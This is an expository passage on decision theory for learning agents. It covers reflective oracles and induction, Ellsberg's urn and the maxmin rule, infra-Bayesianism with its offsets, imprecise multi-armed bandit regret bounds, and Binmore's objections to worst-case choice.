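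Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge on the truth if its mixture of universes contains a grain of truth. Agents that meet this condition come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response given its own beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to everyone else's. The agent must also give every possible action a positive probability. This prevents the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible value for the untaken $10.

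To supply the grain of truth, they construct a reflective universal inductor, a mixture of universes whose programs can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. A universe can therefore contain agents that use the same mixture to predict it. They prove that this mixture and a consistent oracle for it exist. The programs can make only a limited number of queries for each digit they output, so agents in these universes can plan optimally only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles don't have this restriction.

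Kusum applies reflective oracles to pure prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by mixing a large class of hypotheses that programs can express, giving simpler ones more weight. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for a class of hypotheses can itself belong to that class. Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a pattern even if no hypothesis describes the whole sequence.

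Suppose every even-numbered digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats the digit before it, but the odd-numbered digits follow no computable rule. One hypothesis in the predictor's class copies the predictor's own probabilities for the odd-numbered digits and gives each repetition probability 1. It has some weight in the predictor, say 2⁻²⁰. Because the hypothesis and the predictor assign the same probabilities to the odd-numbered digits, the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even-numbered digits can never fall below 2⁻²⁰. The predictor can therefore give a correct even-numbered digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence is. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn even this pattern, although a rescaled version succeeds.

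A hypothesis can also give a range, such as a chance between 0.3 and 0.6 that the next digit is 1. Kusum proves that if the range is correct, the predictions almost surely approach it. The agent's model then only has to contain a correct partial description of the world, though the predictor still needs the oracle.

### Ellsberg's urn and the maxmin rule

We can also let the agent's own beliefs be ranges of probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can win a prize by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black, which would make "red or yellow" more likely than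 "black or yellow". The preferences also violate Savage's second postulate, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms that allow such preferences. They weakened the independence axiom so that mixing the same C into two options has to preserve a preference only when C is equally good in every state. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which tossing a coin to choose between two equally good options is at least as good as either. An agent satisfies these and their other axioms exactly when it has a utility function and a set of probability functions and follows the maxmin rule, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set.

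For the urn, the set could contain every probability function that gives red 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. If the prize has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, the bets have these values:

| Bet | Range of expected utilities | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule gives both of the usual preferences. To test independence, suppose there is an even chance that a bet on yellow will replace whichever bet you choose. The lowest value is then 1/6 for red and 1/3 for black, because yellow does well exactly when black does badly, so the preference for red reverses. If the replacement is instead a known 50% chance of the prize, the lowest values are 5/12 for red and 1/4 for black, and the preference stays the same.

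An agent that follows the maxmin rule would pay nothing for a $1 ticket on black but wouldn't sell one for less than 67 cents. De Finetti's argument assumes a single price at which the agent will both buy and sell, so it doesn't apply to this agent. Binmore calls that assumption very strong and wonders whether any financier has ever felt bound by it. Cox's theorem doesn't apply either, since the agent has no single number for its belief in black.

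The experimental evidence is mixed. Binmore reports that many experiments have confirmed Ellsberg's prediction, but he and others found little aversion to unknown probabilities when they presented the choice as a small world. He thinks the result depends mainly on whether people suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. If they do, they may avoid black because they distrust the experimenter rather than because they generally dislike unknown probabilities.

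### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, applies the maxmin rule to learning. Each hypothesis can be a partial description of the world, represented by a set of probability functions. For example, a hypothesis might specify the even digits of a sequence and leave the odd ones open. The agent values a policy under each hypothesis by the worst case the hypothesis allows.

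Ordinary conditionalization doesn't work well with such sets. Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays $100 on "red or yellow". She pays $1 to exchange it for one on "black or yellow", and then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both tickets win and she has wasted her dollar. If it isn't, she conditionalizes every probability function in her set, so red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and black from 0 to 2/3. Red has the higher minimum probability, so she pays another dollar to trade back. She ends up poorer than if she had refused both trades, whatever the colour of the ball.

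Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by keeping track of what she would have received if the ball had been yellow. Its hypotheses combine a probability part with an added constant, or offset, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. If b is the probability of black before the draw and the prize is worth 1, both tickets keep an offset of 2/3 − b after she learns that the ball isn't yellow. "Red or yellow" is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1/3 at worst, and "black or yellow" is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, so she keeps the ticket she bought. But her choice now depends on an event she knows didn't happen, so she gives up consequentialism, like the agent that pays after tails in counterfactual mugging.

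Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves learning guarantees for a simpler setting without offsets. Each option has a fixed but unknown set of probability functions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and an adversary picks any function from that option's set. Regret is the best worst-case value, summed over all rounds, minus the agent's expected total earnings. Suppose one option pays 0.6 on average and another pays anything from 0.3 to 0.9. An agent that always takes the first has no regret, even if the second would have paid 0.9 every time.

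These guarantees still require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true as a partial description of the world. The same options must also return on every round with the same sets, so that no choice can do lasting damage. Under further conditions, regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to a tenth.

Kosoy gave no bound on the algorithm's running time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a program can learn in polynomial time with nearly the same regret. In this case, options and outcomes are points in a ball, rewards depend on them linearly, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen option to the average outcome. In a simplified version of their method, the program keeps a region of possible average outcomes. For many rounds, it takes the option whose worst case in that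 region is best, and it enlarges the region if the observed average falls outside it. It never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary doesn't use.

They also show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, which means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. So an agent that stops looking for a complete hypothesis may still need more computation than it can perform.

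### Objections to worst-case choice

Under the maxmin rule, one extreme member of the set can determine the choice. Suppose the walker's credence in rain ranges from 0.05 to 0.55. Leaving the umbrella has higher expected utility than taking it at any credence below 0.5, which covers most of the range. But at 0.55, leaving it has an expected utility of only 4.5, so she takes the umbrella for a guaranteed 5. If she widened the set to allow for everything that could go wrong in a world she doesn't fully understand, every option might have the same terrible worst case, and the rule would give her no guidance. The axioms imply that some set represents her preferences, but they don't determine how wide it should be.

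Binmore doubts that ignorance takes the form of a set of priors, because someone who can't reconcile her gut feelings may not have a list of probability functions to choose from. He proposes that after a surprise, she keep her old credences and use them to set limits on her credences in new events. The lower limit is her credence in the largest old event that guarantees the new one, and the upper limit is her credence in the smallest old event that includes it. If she had distinguished only red from not-red, and her credence in not-red was 2/3, black would get limits of 0 and 2/3.

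Under Binmore's axioms, the value of a bet then depends on an average of the two limits instead of the lower one alone. An equally weighted arithmetic average gives black 1/3, the same as red, while a geometric average gives it 0, which restores the usual preference for red. Binmore prefers the geometric average, partly because it preserves Bayes' rule for updating the limits.
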